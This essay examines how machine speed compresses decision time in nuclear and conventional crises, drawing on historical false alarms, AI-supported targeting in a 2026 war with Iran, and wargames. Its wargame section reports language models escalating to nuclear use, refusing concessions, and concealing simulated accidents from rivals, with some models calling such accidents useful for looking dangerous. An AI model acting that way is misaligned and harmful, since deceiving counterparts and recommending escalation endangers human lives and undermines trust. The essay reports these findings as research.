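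Unlike a missile, a cyber intrusion has no flight time, and the time available to decide on a response varies much more. In January 2003 the Slammer worm infected about 90% of the vulnerable computers on the internet within ten minutes. The NotPetya attack of June 2017 also spread too fast for most victims to stop it, but the British and American governments took nearly eight months to publicly blame Russia's military. Software can speed up detection and cut off an infected network without human approval. It is less able to establish who ordered an attack and why, which may depend on human sources and on politics. A government can usually wait for those answers, because a damaged network does not stop it from responding later. The exception is an intrusion into missile warning or nuclear command systems during a crisis, when leaders might have to decide within minutes whether a blank screen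 was a fault, espionage or the start of an attack.

### What a second sensor is worth

A few more minutes help leaders mainly by letting them wait for more evidence. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given night is 1 in 10,000, and a sensor detects 99% of attacks but also raises a false alarm on 0.1% of quiet nights. Over a million nights there would be 100 attacks, and the sensor would catch 99 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of roughly 1,099 alarms would be real, so a single alarm means about a 9% chance of attack.

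If a second, independent sensor of the same quality also raises the alarm, the chance of a real attack rises to about 99%, because that sensor would confirm 98 of the 99 real attacks but only one of the 1,000 false alarms. If the second sensor detects nothing, the chance falls to about 0.1%, because it would miss only one of the real attacks and would raise no alarm in 999 of the false alarms.

The chance that an alarm signals a real attack depends as much on the starting estimate as on the sensor. In a severe crisis, leaders might put the chance of an attack at 1 in 100. A single alarm would raise that to 91%, and if a second sensor then detected nothing, it would fall to 9%. A frightened government that would strike if the chance exceeded 40%, like the one in the earlier example, would strike after the first alarm but not if it had time to check the second sensor.

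Two sensors help this much only if their errors are independent. Suppose one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms also triggers the second. Two alarms would then mean about a 50% chance of attack rather than 99%, because about 100 of the 1,000 false alarms would appear on both sensors. The United States guards against this by comparing sources that work on different physical principles. Knight-Boyle gives the example of satellites that detect heat and radars that detect the missile itself. Sunlight might cause a false alarm on the satellite, but it would not produce a radar echo.

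Adding a second AI system may not provide the same protection. If two companies train models on the same archive of satellite images, and the archive contains no example of an unusual reflection, both models may mistake that reflection for a launch, even if their code is completely different. Both would also rely on the same satellite, so a fault in its sensor would affect both. An officer who sees two systems agree could easily think the chance of a real launch is 99% when it is closer to 50%, or even to the original 9%.

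### Four alarms and how long they lasted

The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came from faults in computers between the sensors and the people. On 9 November 1979, a test scenario got into the live warning display at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, which then showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, explained what happened in a memo to President Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded to the national security adviser in *NORAD False Alarm*. Officers at other command posts, which received data directly from the sensors, noticed within 60 seconds that the satellites and radars showed nothing. They judged the attack false in less than six minutes, although NORAD took eight to give the all-clear, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. By then, ten fighters had taken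 off, and the president's airborne command post had left without him.

In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip put the digit 2 into messages that should have reported zero missiles. Command posts received reports of 2 and then 200 incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told President Carter that officers had recognised the mistake within two to three minutes because the sensors had registered no attack. He also argued that missiles flew too fast for a warning system to work without automation, so false alerts would sometimes occur and people would have to catch them.

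Petrov had less information to judge by in 1983. A Soviet satellite warning system reported five launches. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think the cause was sunlight reflected from high clouds over an American missile base straight into a satellite's sensors. The Soviet Union had brought these satellites into service that year to extend its warning time from about 15 minutes to about 30, but they also introduced a new kind of false alarm. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* reports that an alert had already gone automatically to the general staff, and that Petrov took less than five minutes to judge it false.

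Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* points out that ground radar showed nothing, but would not have detected real missiles until some minutes later. A lack of detections is evidence only once the sensor could have detected something. Petrov instead relied mainly on the pattern of the attack, since he did not believe the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Forden and colleagues report that Moscow later added a satellite that watched the American bases from a very different angle, so that the same reflection could not blind the sensors at both angles.

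On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian research rocket might be a missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice never reached them. According to PBS, the danger ended eight minutes after the alarm, when the objects fell into the sea. President Yeltsin said that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, and one former CIA official called it the most dangerous moment of the missile age. But Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) also quotes Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, who doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day and rates the danger at 3 out of 10. Podvig's view seems more plausible because, he says, the Russian system is not designed to launch in response to a single missile.

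These alarms took between two and eight minutes to resolve, about as long as an American president would have for the whole decision. It is reassuring that officers resolved the American cases before the president had to decide anything, but they did so in peacetime and with working sensors that plainly contradicted the display. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the 1979 and 1980 alerts could have gone much worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time, or if tense relations had made officers more nervous.

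### Ten seconds at a Patriot battery

Air-defence crews have far less time to decide than a president does. On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile, so the Patriot crew believed they were the target. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* reports that the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, after the system wrongly reported a ballistic missile.

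Rare errors can still kill people when a system tracks enough aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the invasion, so an error on one flight in 20,000 would be enough to cause two shootdowns. Iraqi aircraft hardly flew at all, so any given aircraft was very likely friendly. When enemies are this rare, even a good classifier can be wrong in most of the cases where it reports one. Missile alarms have the same problem when an attack is unlikely.

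Operators often miss this because of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine reports without checking it properly. Time pressure makes it worse. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites research on drivers who take back control from an automated car. With less than about three seconds, they cannot form even a minimal picture of the situation, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. The comparison with a missile crew is loose, and the Tornado case suggests that extra seconds are not enough by themselves. The crew may have had more than seven seconds, but they had no good second source to consult.

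### Two machines that answer each other

One side's mistake could become more dangerous if the rival's forces also reacted automatically. In 1980, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their own warning system and respond to it, setting off a chain reaction, and an official would not rule it out.

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, helped to popularise the term "flash war" for a fast version of such a reaction, by analogy with the stock-market crash of May 2010, in which trading programs accelerated a sudden fall in prices. Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer worked out the danger for autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). The loop could run like this:

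1. Two navies patrol the same strait with armed drones, and both have authorised their drones to defend themselves.
2. Sunlight flashes off the water, and a drone from the first navy classifies it as a missile launch.
3. The drone jams the nearest foreign radar and turns towards it, which its programmers intended as a defensive move.
4. The second navy's software treats jamming and a close approach as signs of an attack, and its drones fire.
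5. The first navy's other drones now detect a real attack and fire back.
6. Commanders on both sides learn of the battle after it has begun, and each navy's records show the other acting first.

A fight grows or shrinks depending on the size of each reply. If each side destroys half as many drones as it has just lost, a fight that begins with eight losses continues with four, two and one, and then stops. If each side destroys one and a half times as many as it has just lost, a single lost drone leads to about 58 in the tenth reply. At two seconds per reply, that takes 20 seconds, so speed can remove the chance to stop the growth even though it does not cause it. Horowitz's *When Speed Kills* examines two features of autonomous weapons, greater operational speed and less human control over battlefield choices.

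Decision-support software could produce a slower version of this, with people still making decisions. In *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality*, Watson imagines a crisis in the western Pacific in which software detects unusual fleet movements near a disputed strait and issues an alert. Other programs reposition missile defences and draw up options for striking first. Within minutes, leaders receive a briefing with confidence scores and recommended responses, though nobody is yet sure what the fleet is doing. Meanwhile, the rival can see the missile defences moving. A human approves every important step, but only after the software has flagged which events look urgent.

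No war is known to have started this way. Drones crossed the border in large numbers during the India-Pakistan crisis of May 2025, but the fighting ended after four days. The loop also requires several conditions at once. The forces must be close together and have automatic permission to fire, each reply must be at least as large as the last, and nobody must be able to interrupt in time. The mechanism is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for or against it. The two Patriot shootdowns do show that misclassification can lead to firing in real combat.

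### The pace of AI-supported targeting

The American and Israeli war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the best recent evidence of how much AI speeds up military operations. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, partly thanks to AI. *ΗΠΑ και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, from the Greek outlet Newsbeast, draws on the *Financial Times* and gives about 2,000 targets in four days. It quotes the Utrecht researcher Jessica Dorsey, who notes that the coalition against Islamic State took six months to carry out about that many strikes in Iraq and Syria. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the total at 13,000 after a month.

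A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but people had longer than that to consider each target because many teams worked at once and planners had probably chosen many of the targets before the war. The pace after three weeks may be a better guide to what the system could sustain. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites an estimate of 300 to 500 targets a day at that point from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Claims about the speed of each decision are weaker. The claim that such software cuts the path from detection to strike "from hours to seconds" comes from the chief executive of Palantir, which sells it.

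Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian summary of American press reports, says that about 20 people could now do in hours what had taken 2,000 analysts weeks. Newsbeast reports that the head of the American agency that analyses satellite imagery has set a goal of 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That is enough time to read a summary and look at a picture, but probably not to check whether the information behind them is still correct.

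Outdated information may have caused the war's worst known civilian incident. A preliminary Pentagon inquiry found that an American cruise missile had probably hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 165 people, most of them schoolgirls. Money.bg reports that the strike relied on old coordinates, although public satellite images showed that the school had been separate from the neighbouring military site since about 2017. It remains unclear whether AI played any part. A few more minutes of checking could have caught this kind of error, but processing the same database faster would not have.

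Faster targeting has not clearly led to more care elsewhere either. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined early American use of the Maven targeting system in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. Despite the fast start to the war with Iran, O'Connor reports that Iran was still attacking American forces in the region almost nine months later. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

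The opening strikes also show how fast operations can shorten the other side's decision time. They killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, within the first 24 hours. A government that expects to lose its leaders and command posts on the first day has a reason to let junior commanders fire without approval, or to build something like the Soviet Perimetr system. Either would make retaliation more certain and give senior leaders less control over it.

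### Can faster machines give time back?

Faster processing can give people more time to decide, as Horowitz has argued. For the submarine-launched missile, it could be the only way to give a president any time at all. Software might also compare more sensors than a human team could follow, and quickly flag when radar data do not support a satellite warning. The officers in 1979 took about a minute to make that comparison, and a well-designed program might take a second.

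Software that saves time gives people longer to decide only if commanders use the time that way. If it cuts a three-hour assessment to ten minutes, a headquarters can spend the time saved checking the target, or it can move on to the next one. In Iran, the U.S. military seems mostly to have moved on. This fits Feldstein's description of the military using these systems primarily to generate as many valuable targets as possible. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* concludes that analysts still need to know when to question a machine's recommendation, which takes time as well as skill. Commanders may also feel pressure not to use the saved time to think, because the enemy could fire in the meantime.

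Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, raises a different objection to the fear of machine-paced escalation. She argues that governments respond to an attack's target, damage and death toll, and that AI by itself neither raises nor lowers the nuclear threshold. Experts at her study's workshop discussed a hypothetical attack on the Baltic region by a mass of AI-enabled drones. They preferred to respond with diplomacy and electronic warfare, and considered a nuclear burst to disable the drones' electronics politically unacceptable. This is some evidence that AI does not frighten experts into extreme choices, but they discussed the attack without a deadline.

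Kunertova also accepts that speed and opacity leave more room for human error and misperception. This is compatible with the idea that leaders may judge an incident entirely by its effects, because there will be more effects to judge if automated forces have been fighting for ten minutes before anyone briefs the leaders. She recommends that NATO agree on its response triggers in advance and delegate authority for when there is too little time to consult. Leaders would then have months instead of minutes to think about the decision, but they would have to make it before knowing what had happened.

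## What wargames, experiments and simulations show about escalation

Researchers cannot run experiments on real wars, so they use wargames and survey experiments to study how faster machines might affect escalation. In a wargame, people or computer models play governments or commanders in an invented crisis. In a survey experiment, people read different versions of a story and say how they would respond. These studies bear on three separate claims: that speed causes escalation, that machines cause it, and that communication or disclosure calms a crisis. Deterrence by predictability depends most on the claim about communication or disclosure, which researchers have tested least.

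### Does speed cause escalation?

The best-known wargame about machine speed comes from *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. In its scenario, China dominates its region while the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it, and every side has autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. In a RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong says the machines escalated in ways that people did not expect and could not manage.

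This was one exploratory game. It had no second version in which players faced the same crisis with slower systems, so it can't show how much of the escalation came from speed and how much from a tense scenario or unfamiliar weapons. A better test would randomly assign groups either three or thirty minutes to respond to the same warning.

A more recent set of simulations tests the effect of knowing when a crisis will end, which is different from time pressure. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and the other twelve had a known deadline of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of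 its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Against other models, it won none of its four open-ended games and six of its eight games with a deadline.

The deadline limited the number of turns, but GPT-5.2 had as long to think about the last turn as about the first. On the last turn, a losing side had no later chance to recover. In one contest over resources, GPT-5.2 justified nuclear use on that turn by writing that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". Its position was closer to that of a government whose opportunity is about to disappear than to that of a president with seven minutes to decide. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the stakes. Still, the result points to a risk in designing crisis pauses. If a cooling-off period ends at a known hour and one side expects to be worse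 off afterwards, that side has a reason to strike before it ends.

### When machines replace people

Drones might make a crisis less dangerous, because nobody dies when a rival shoots one down. Erik Lin-Greenberg tested this in *Wargame of Drones* (2022) by having national security professionals play versions of a crisis in which the rival shot down either a crewed aircraft or a drone. Players retaliated less forcefully when they lost a drone.

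Something similar happened in RAND's game. Its designers had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anybody caring, but the fighting went on to kill people. Wong recalls that the first deaths "really raised the temperature" and changed the game. In a real case in June 2019, Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the likely deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. He may have had other reasons, including a reluctance to start a war.

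Drones could make a crisis more dangerous even if governments react more mildly to each loss, because governments may send drones where they would not risk a pilot. Suppose the loss of a crewed aircraft leads to serious fighting 20% of the time and the loss of a drone only 5% of the time. If using drones leads to five shootdowns instead of one, the expected number of serious fights rises from 0.20 to 0.25. The drones in Lin-Greenberg's games had remote pilots, and the games tested reactions to losing a machine. A government might react very differently if an autonomous weapon killed its sailors.

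Drones may also be weaker tripwires, because losing one matters less than losing a crewed system. RAND concluded from its game that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, although replacing crews with machines did not necessarily look like a weaker commitment to allies. Players also showed commitment by changing the autonomy settings of their systems. This resembles Schelling's rocking boat, because a commander who hands more control to a machine makes a clash harder to stop. The commander also gives up decision time just when leaders may need it. A rival may learn of the change only when the machines start reacting faster.

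Survey evidence suggests that automated nuclear threats can work. In *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), Schwartz and Horowitz asked British members of parliament and members of the public about a crisis in which Russia invades Estonia. Respondents found automated nuclear threats more credible than other threats and could be more willing to back down when faced with them. However, the respondents had nothing at stake, and the experiment did not test whether the automated systems would be safe. Schwartz and Horowitz call such systems extremely dangerous.

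### Language models as leaders and advisers

Most recent experiments put language models in charge of invented states or ask them what a state should do. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear use. Models may still influence the assessments and options that leaders see. The experiments are therefore mainly relevant to decision-support software, and much less to a flash war between drones, whose control software usually works quite differently.

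In an early study from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4, each play eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 possible actions. As Elbaum and Panter (2025) recount in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, all of the models were prone to sudden escalation, and the researchers found no pattern that would predict it. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained with human feedback, was the most aggressive.

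In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Their answers overlapped a good deal, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario strongly affected the models' choices. The models were also poor at imitating different kinds of people, since telling them that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made little difference to what they chose.

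Elbaum and Panter partly repeated Rivera's experiment to see whether ordinary users could reduce escalation. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran each version ten times. Without changes, the model's average escalation score was 6.37 per country. Reducing the randomness of its output almost to zero lowered the score to 3.33. Prompting it to consider de-escalation before acting lowered the score to 2.76 and eliminated nuclear actions, which had occurred about six times in the ten unmodified runs. But every version escalated to some degree, and the study covered only one model and one starting scenario. It also didn't measure whether countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave in to every demand could have received a very low score.

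Nuclear use was far more common in Payne's games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of them, and at least one threatened a strategic strike in 76%. The table shows the share of games in which each model reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
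| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident turned a lesser nuclear action into a full attack. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or attack, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time.

The rules help to explain these results. The side that chose the more forceful action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Backing down therefore put a side at a disadvantage, while civilian deaths did not affect who won.

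League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suggest that such goals may be the main cause. In their game, two nuclear-armed states had a border dispute, and the models playing them set their own aims. The states found ways to avoid war, even after League and Dawson gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. Telling that side instead to resolve the dispute on its own terms led to nuclear use. The evidence is slight because they ran each version only a few times. Their models also described their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu, and League and Dawson admit they don't know which difference mattered.

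Jensen and colleagues tested a much larger set of cases and found the models far less aggressive. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and eight models answered each version of each question five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of their answers. Most of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

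The models were also inconsistent. When asked the same escalation question five times, they gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. For comparison, an adviser who gave a particular answer 85% of the time would give it five times in a row about 44% of the time. An officer who asks once could easily mistake a chance answer for the model's usual recommendation. The test format is also limited, because each question stands alone and no rival responds to the answer.

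*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found much higher rates of nuclear use in a different scenario. A model advises a nuclear-armed country in the final round of a game against a rival that cannot retaliate, so launching always wins. In English, Gemini 3.1 Pro launched every time in two of the three scenarios. A model is hard to describe as hawkish or restrained when its rate of nuclear use can be 1.9% in one study and 100% in another. Rates also varied with language. When its side was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and in none of the Japanese ones.

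### Does communication or disclosure calm a crisis?

*Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), comes closest to testing disclosure. In 2023 CSIS ran two games with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They played Green, a nuclear power whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear rival, Purple. CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups. One received an intelligence estimate of how far Purple had integrated AI into its forces and decision-making, while the other knew only that Purple had such systems. Everything else was the same. The crisis began with diplomacy, moved on to a limited missile strike, and ended with widespread conventional attacks on Green and its ally.

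The information made no statistically significant difference to most outcomes, including the overall strength of the players' first response, the parts of Purple's forces they chose to attack, and their estimate of the nuclear risk. In the last round, however, the informed players preferred limited strikes, while the others favoured a stronger conventional response. The uninformed players had also probed more in the first round, when about 60% of their choices were of medium strength, compared with 36% in the informed group.

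This is modest support for disclosure. With roughly 15 players in each group, the game would probably miss even a large effect. If 30% of one group and 60% of the other really favoured a forceful response, detecting the difference reliably would take about 42 players in each. The one significant difference might also be due to chance. CSIS reports at least six comparisons, and with six independent comparisons and no real effects, at least one would still appear significant about 26% of the time.

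The game also differed from disclosure between rivals because Green's players got their information from their own intelligence services. They might have trusted it less if Purple had volunteered it. CSIS had fixed Purple's moves in advance, so Purple would escalate whatever Green did. The game could therefore test whether information made Green more cautious, but not whether talking to Purple would end the crisis.

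The game also revealed a possible drawback of openness, since a government that explains how its AI works may show its rival what to attack. The informed players discussed attacking the part of Purple's network that supports decisions, partly to slow the crisis down, and considered ways to confuse its software. Such an attack might cause Purple's leaders to lose track of the battle and assume that something worse was coming.

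In Payne's simulations, nuclear-level actions carried a 5–15% chance of an accident that made them one to three steps more severe. The simulation revealed the accident only to the side responsible. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts suggested that the models consider telling the other side, but none ever did, so the games can't show whether an explanation would have helped. Some models' reasoning described an accident as useful because it made them look more willing to take risks, and their rivals treated the accidents as deliberate. The games do show that a player may stay silent if looking dangerous gives it an advantage, which is a problem for any channel that relies on governments to report their own mistakes.

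Another result suggests that foreseeable restraint can be unsafe. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 usually did what it had announced, and its rivals treated its announcements as credible. They predicted that it would hold back, so they kept advancing, as an opportunist would.

Payne argues that high credibility on both sides can speed up a conflict, citing a game in which Claude played against itself and reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. But GPT-5.2 also had high credibility when it played against itself, and that game lasted all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. One game of each kind cannot establish a general rule, but the contrast suggests that what the two sides are credibly committed to do matters a good deal.

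Claude's record also shows how a rival can misuse predictability. Its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but went beyond them 70% of the time at middle levels. Its opponents failed to adjust even though they could see the pattern. Similarly, how navies behave in hundreds of routine encounters where they follow the rules may be weak evidence of what they would do in a serious crisis.

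There is little evidence on how people react when a foreign machine causes harm. James Igoe Walsh's *Political Accountability and Autonomous Weapons* (2015) reports a survey experiment about who is to blame when an autonomous weapon's mission goes wrong. Participants still held political and military leaders responsible, though they also blamed designers and programmers. This suggests that blaming the software would not excuse a government. But the experiment was about responsibility, and people who hold a foreign government responsible for an accident may not support a military response.

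An explanation also has to be believable. Suppose half of all such incidents are accidents, and a government always admits to real accidents but also passes off 60% of its deliberate attacks as accidents. Its explanation would raise the chance that an incident was an accident only from 50% to 62.5%. If the government also had to provide data that it could convincingly fake in only 10% of deliberate attacks, the chance would rise to 91%. A useful experiment would give different groups silence, a bare explanation, an apology, or an explanation with evidence, and ask each group how much retaliation it wanted. It would have to include officials as well as the public, because officials may know more about how software fails and be more suspicious of the excuse.

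### How far to trust a low-stakes game

An essay in War on the Rocks points out that there have been no nuclear wars between states to observe. Researchers therefore can't check whether a game in which 95% of crises turn nuclear is too pessimistic, or whether one in which nobody uses nuclear weapons is too hopeful. They can only compare games against less extreme crises, theory or other games.

Because nobody dies in a wargame, a player can order a strike out of curiosity. Low stakes could also make players more restrained than they would be in reality, since they haven't lost a friend and aren't afraid of losing a capital city. League and Dawson add that games bias players toward action. Experts who have given up a day to play will usually want to do something, but waiting may be the best decision in a real crisis, as Petrov's case suggests.

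A researcher can run language models hundreds of times in a few hours, which removes some practical difficulties. But repeated runs only measure how a model behaves in one set-up. A thousand runs would establish a launch rate of 40% to within about three percentage points, but the rate rose from 40% to 93% when Touchent added a sentence telling Claude Sonnet to do all its reasoning in English. Models may also repeat history instead of responding to the game. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever else had happened.

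Comparisons between two versions of a game are more trustworthy than the rates measured in either one. If players retaliate less for a drone than for a crewed aircraft, the artificial setting affects both results, so its effect may largely cancel out in the comparison. League and Dawson propose such a comparison, with a few hundred runs of a single model, to separate the effect of assigned goals from the effect of choosing moves from a menu.

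But low stakes can also distort comparisons, especially those about apologies. Someone reading about an imaginary collision may accept a good explanation at once, but a president whose sailors have just died would hear it while their families were on television and the opposition was demanding a response. An experiment could therefore correctly show that apologies help but greatly exaggerate how much.

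## Delays, limits and encounter rules that give time back

Leaders can win back some decision time by slowing their own forces. For nuclear weapons, the main way is de-alerting, which means adding physical steps before a missile can launch. In autumn 1991, President George H. W. Bush took American bombers and 450 older land-based missiles off alert, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded by standing down Soviet bombers and 503 missiles.

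### Taking missiles off alert

Some de-alerting steps give back more time than others. If technicians lock a safety switch inside each silo, someone has to visit every silo to undo it, which might take hours. If they store the warheads away from the missiles, getting the missiles ready could take days or weeks. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin gained almost no time when they agreed in 1994 to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries, because crews could restore the old targets within minutes.

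If silo missiles needed 24 hours of preparation, they could not escape an attack that arrives in half an hour, so the American president would have no reason to decide within seven minutes. Submarines would carry out any retaliation. But an attacker could count on hitting the silo missiles before they could launch, which matters more to a state that keeps most of its warheads on land.

De-alerting is most likely to fail in a crisis, when one side may start putting its missiles back on alert. Suppose both sides need 24 hours to do this, and the second side notices after six hours and starts at once. For six hours, only the first side will have silo missiles ready to fire. If those missiles could disarm the second side, both sides have a reason to start at the first hint of trouble, and each will see the other's preparations as a step towards war. If the second side has submarines hidden at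 sea, a six-hour lead is worth much less. De-alerting is therefore safest for states whose forces could survive an attack, although those states have the least need to launch quickly.

### Keeping forces apart

Keep-out distances delay the moment when one side's forces can threaten the other's, but the faster those forces travel, the shorter the delay. A drone boat travelling at 40 knots takes 18 minutes to cover 12 nautical miles. An aircraft at 480 knots covers the same distance in 90 seconds, and a missile flying a kilometre a second covers it in 22 seconds. To get ten minutes' warning of the aircraft, a ship would need a keep-out distance of 80 nautical miles, but the Taiwan Strait is only about 70 nautical miles wide at its narrowest point.

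Keep-out zones are also hardest to agree on in disputed areas, where they would be most useful. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, suggests making some of these areas off-limits to autonomous systems, but warns that a government may think staying out weakens its claim to them. Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, suggests that the United States and China could agree in advance on the *types* of area where uncrewed craft would operate unarmed. Either military could then announce such an area when tensions rose, so neither would have to accept a permanent boundary.

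Limits on weapons can slow a fight even when the two sides fail to stay apart. India and China have agreements that restrict military activity along their disputed border, and both sides have generally avoided using firearms there. In June 2020, their troops fought in the Galwan valley with fists, stones and clubs. At least 20 Indian and four Chinese soldiers died, but Horowitz and Scharre think the agreements probably reduced the death toll. A fight with clubs also leaves commanders more time to intervene than one with machine guns.

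### Requiring a human decision

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement has no legal force, sets no minimum time for that decision, and does not cover conventional weapons or the software that produces the warning. Checking that a rival keeps its word is a separate problem.

Most states would give up little by agreeing to human control. Horowitz and Scharre point out that most would sign such a commitment only if they already meant to keep humans in charge, so a rival's cheating would do them little harm. A state that wants a system like the Soviet Perimetr to guarantee retaliation would give up more.

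A rule gains time only if it requires more than human approval. It could require a second officer to check the target against a separate source, or forbid approval until a set interval has passed. *Governing Acceleration*, an April 2026 essay in Oxford Political Review, proposes structured delays for high-risk decisions and separate teams that challenge a machine's recommendation before anyone acts on it. The essay adds that political leaders would have to accept the consequences of slowing down. These could be severe for a leader who waited while an attack succeeded.

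Human approval also depends on communications, which an enemy will try to jam. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* notes that many remotely piloted craft may have autonomous functions that start when the link fails. Jamming could therefore remove the human from the decision. A government can prevent this by programming craft to hold fire and return home when they lose contact, but an enemy could then defeat them by jamming the link. Governments are more likely to accept that weakness in peacetime patrols than in war.

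### Waiting until the software is sure

A confidence threshold stops software from acting until it reaches a set level of certainty. *The Politics of Speed*, a United Nations University essay, describes a chain reaction between two sides' machines that starts when one system estimates a 70% chance of aggression and adopts a defensive posture.

Suppose the first system had to estimate a 99% chance of attack before changing its posture. If each new reading triples the odds of an attack, the system needs four more readings to rise from 70% to 99%. At one reading every 30 seconds, the threshold gives people two minutes. If no attack is under way, some of those readings will probably lower the estimate.

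This works only if the new readings do not depend on what the first side does. If its ships change course while the software waits and the rival's ships turn to follow, the software may count that turn as new evidence of an attack. Its confidence could then pass 99% because of its own side's behaviour. The threshold also gives little protection if the software is right only 80% of the time when it reports 99% certainty. Real attacks are so rare that a military would struggle to discover this overconfidence before a crisis.

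### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

The best-measured example of an automatic pause comes from the stock market. On 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling when they dropped more than another 5% within minutes, then quickly recovered, according to *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators of futures and shares.

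Much of the trouble began with a large investor's program for selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the contracts at first, then began selling them aggressively. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. Soon the traders were mostly passing contracts back and forth among themselves, because too few other investors wanted to buy.

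At 2:45:28 p.m. on May 6, 2010, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), quoted at length by Mother Jones (2010), found that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the pause. Prices stabilised when trading resumed. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the original program nevertheless kept selling until 2:51, when the market was already rising. The pause therefore seems to have worked by interrupting other traders' reactions, although a single event cannot prove that prices would have kept falling without it.

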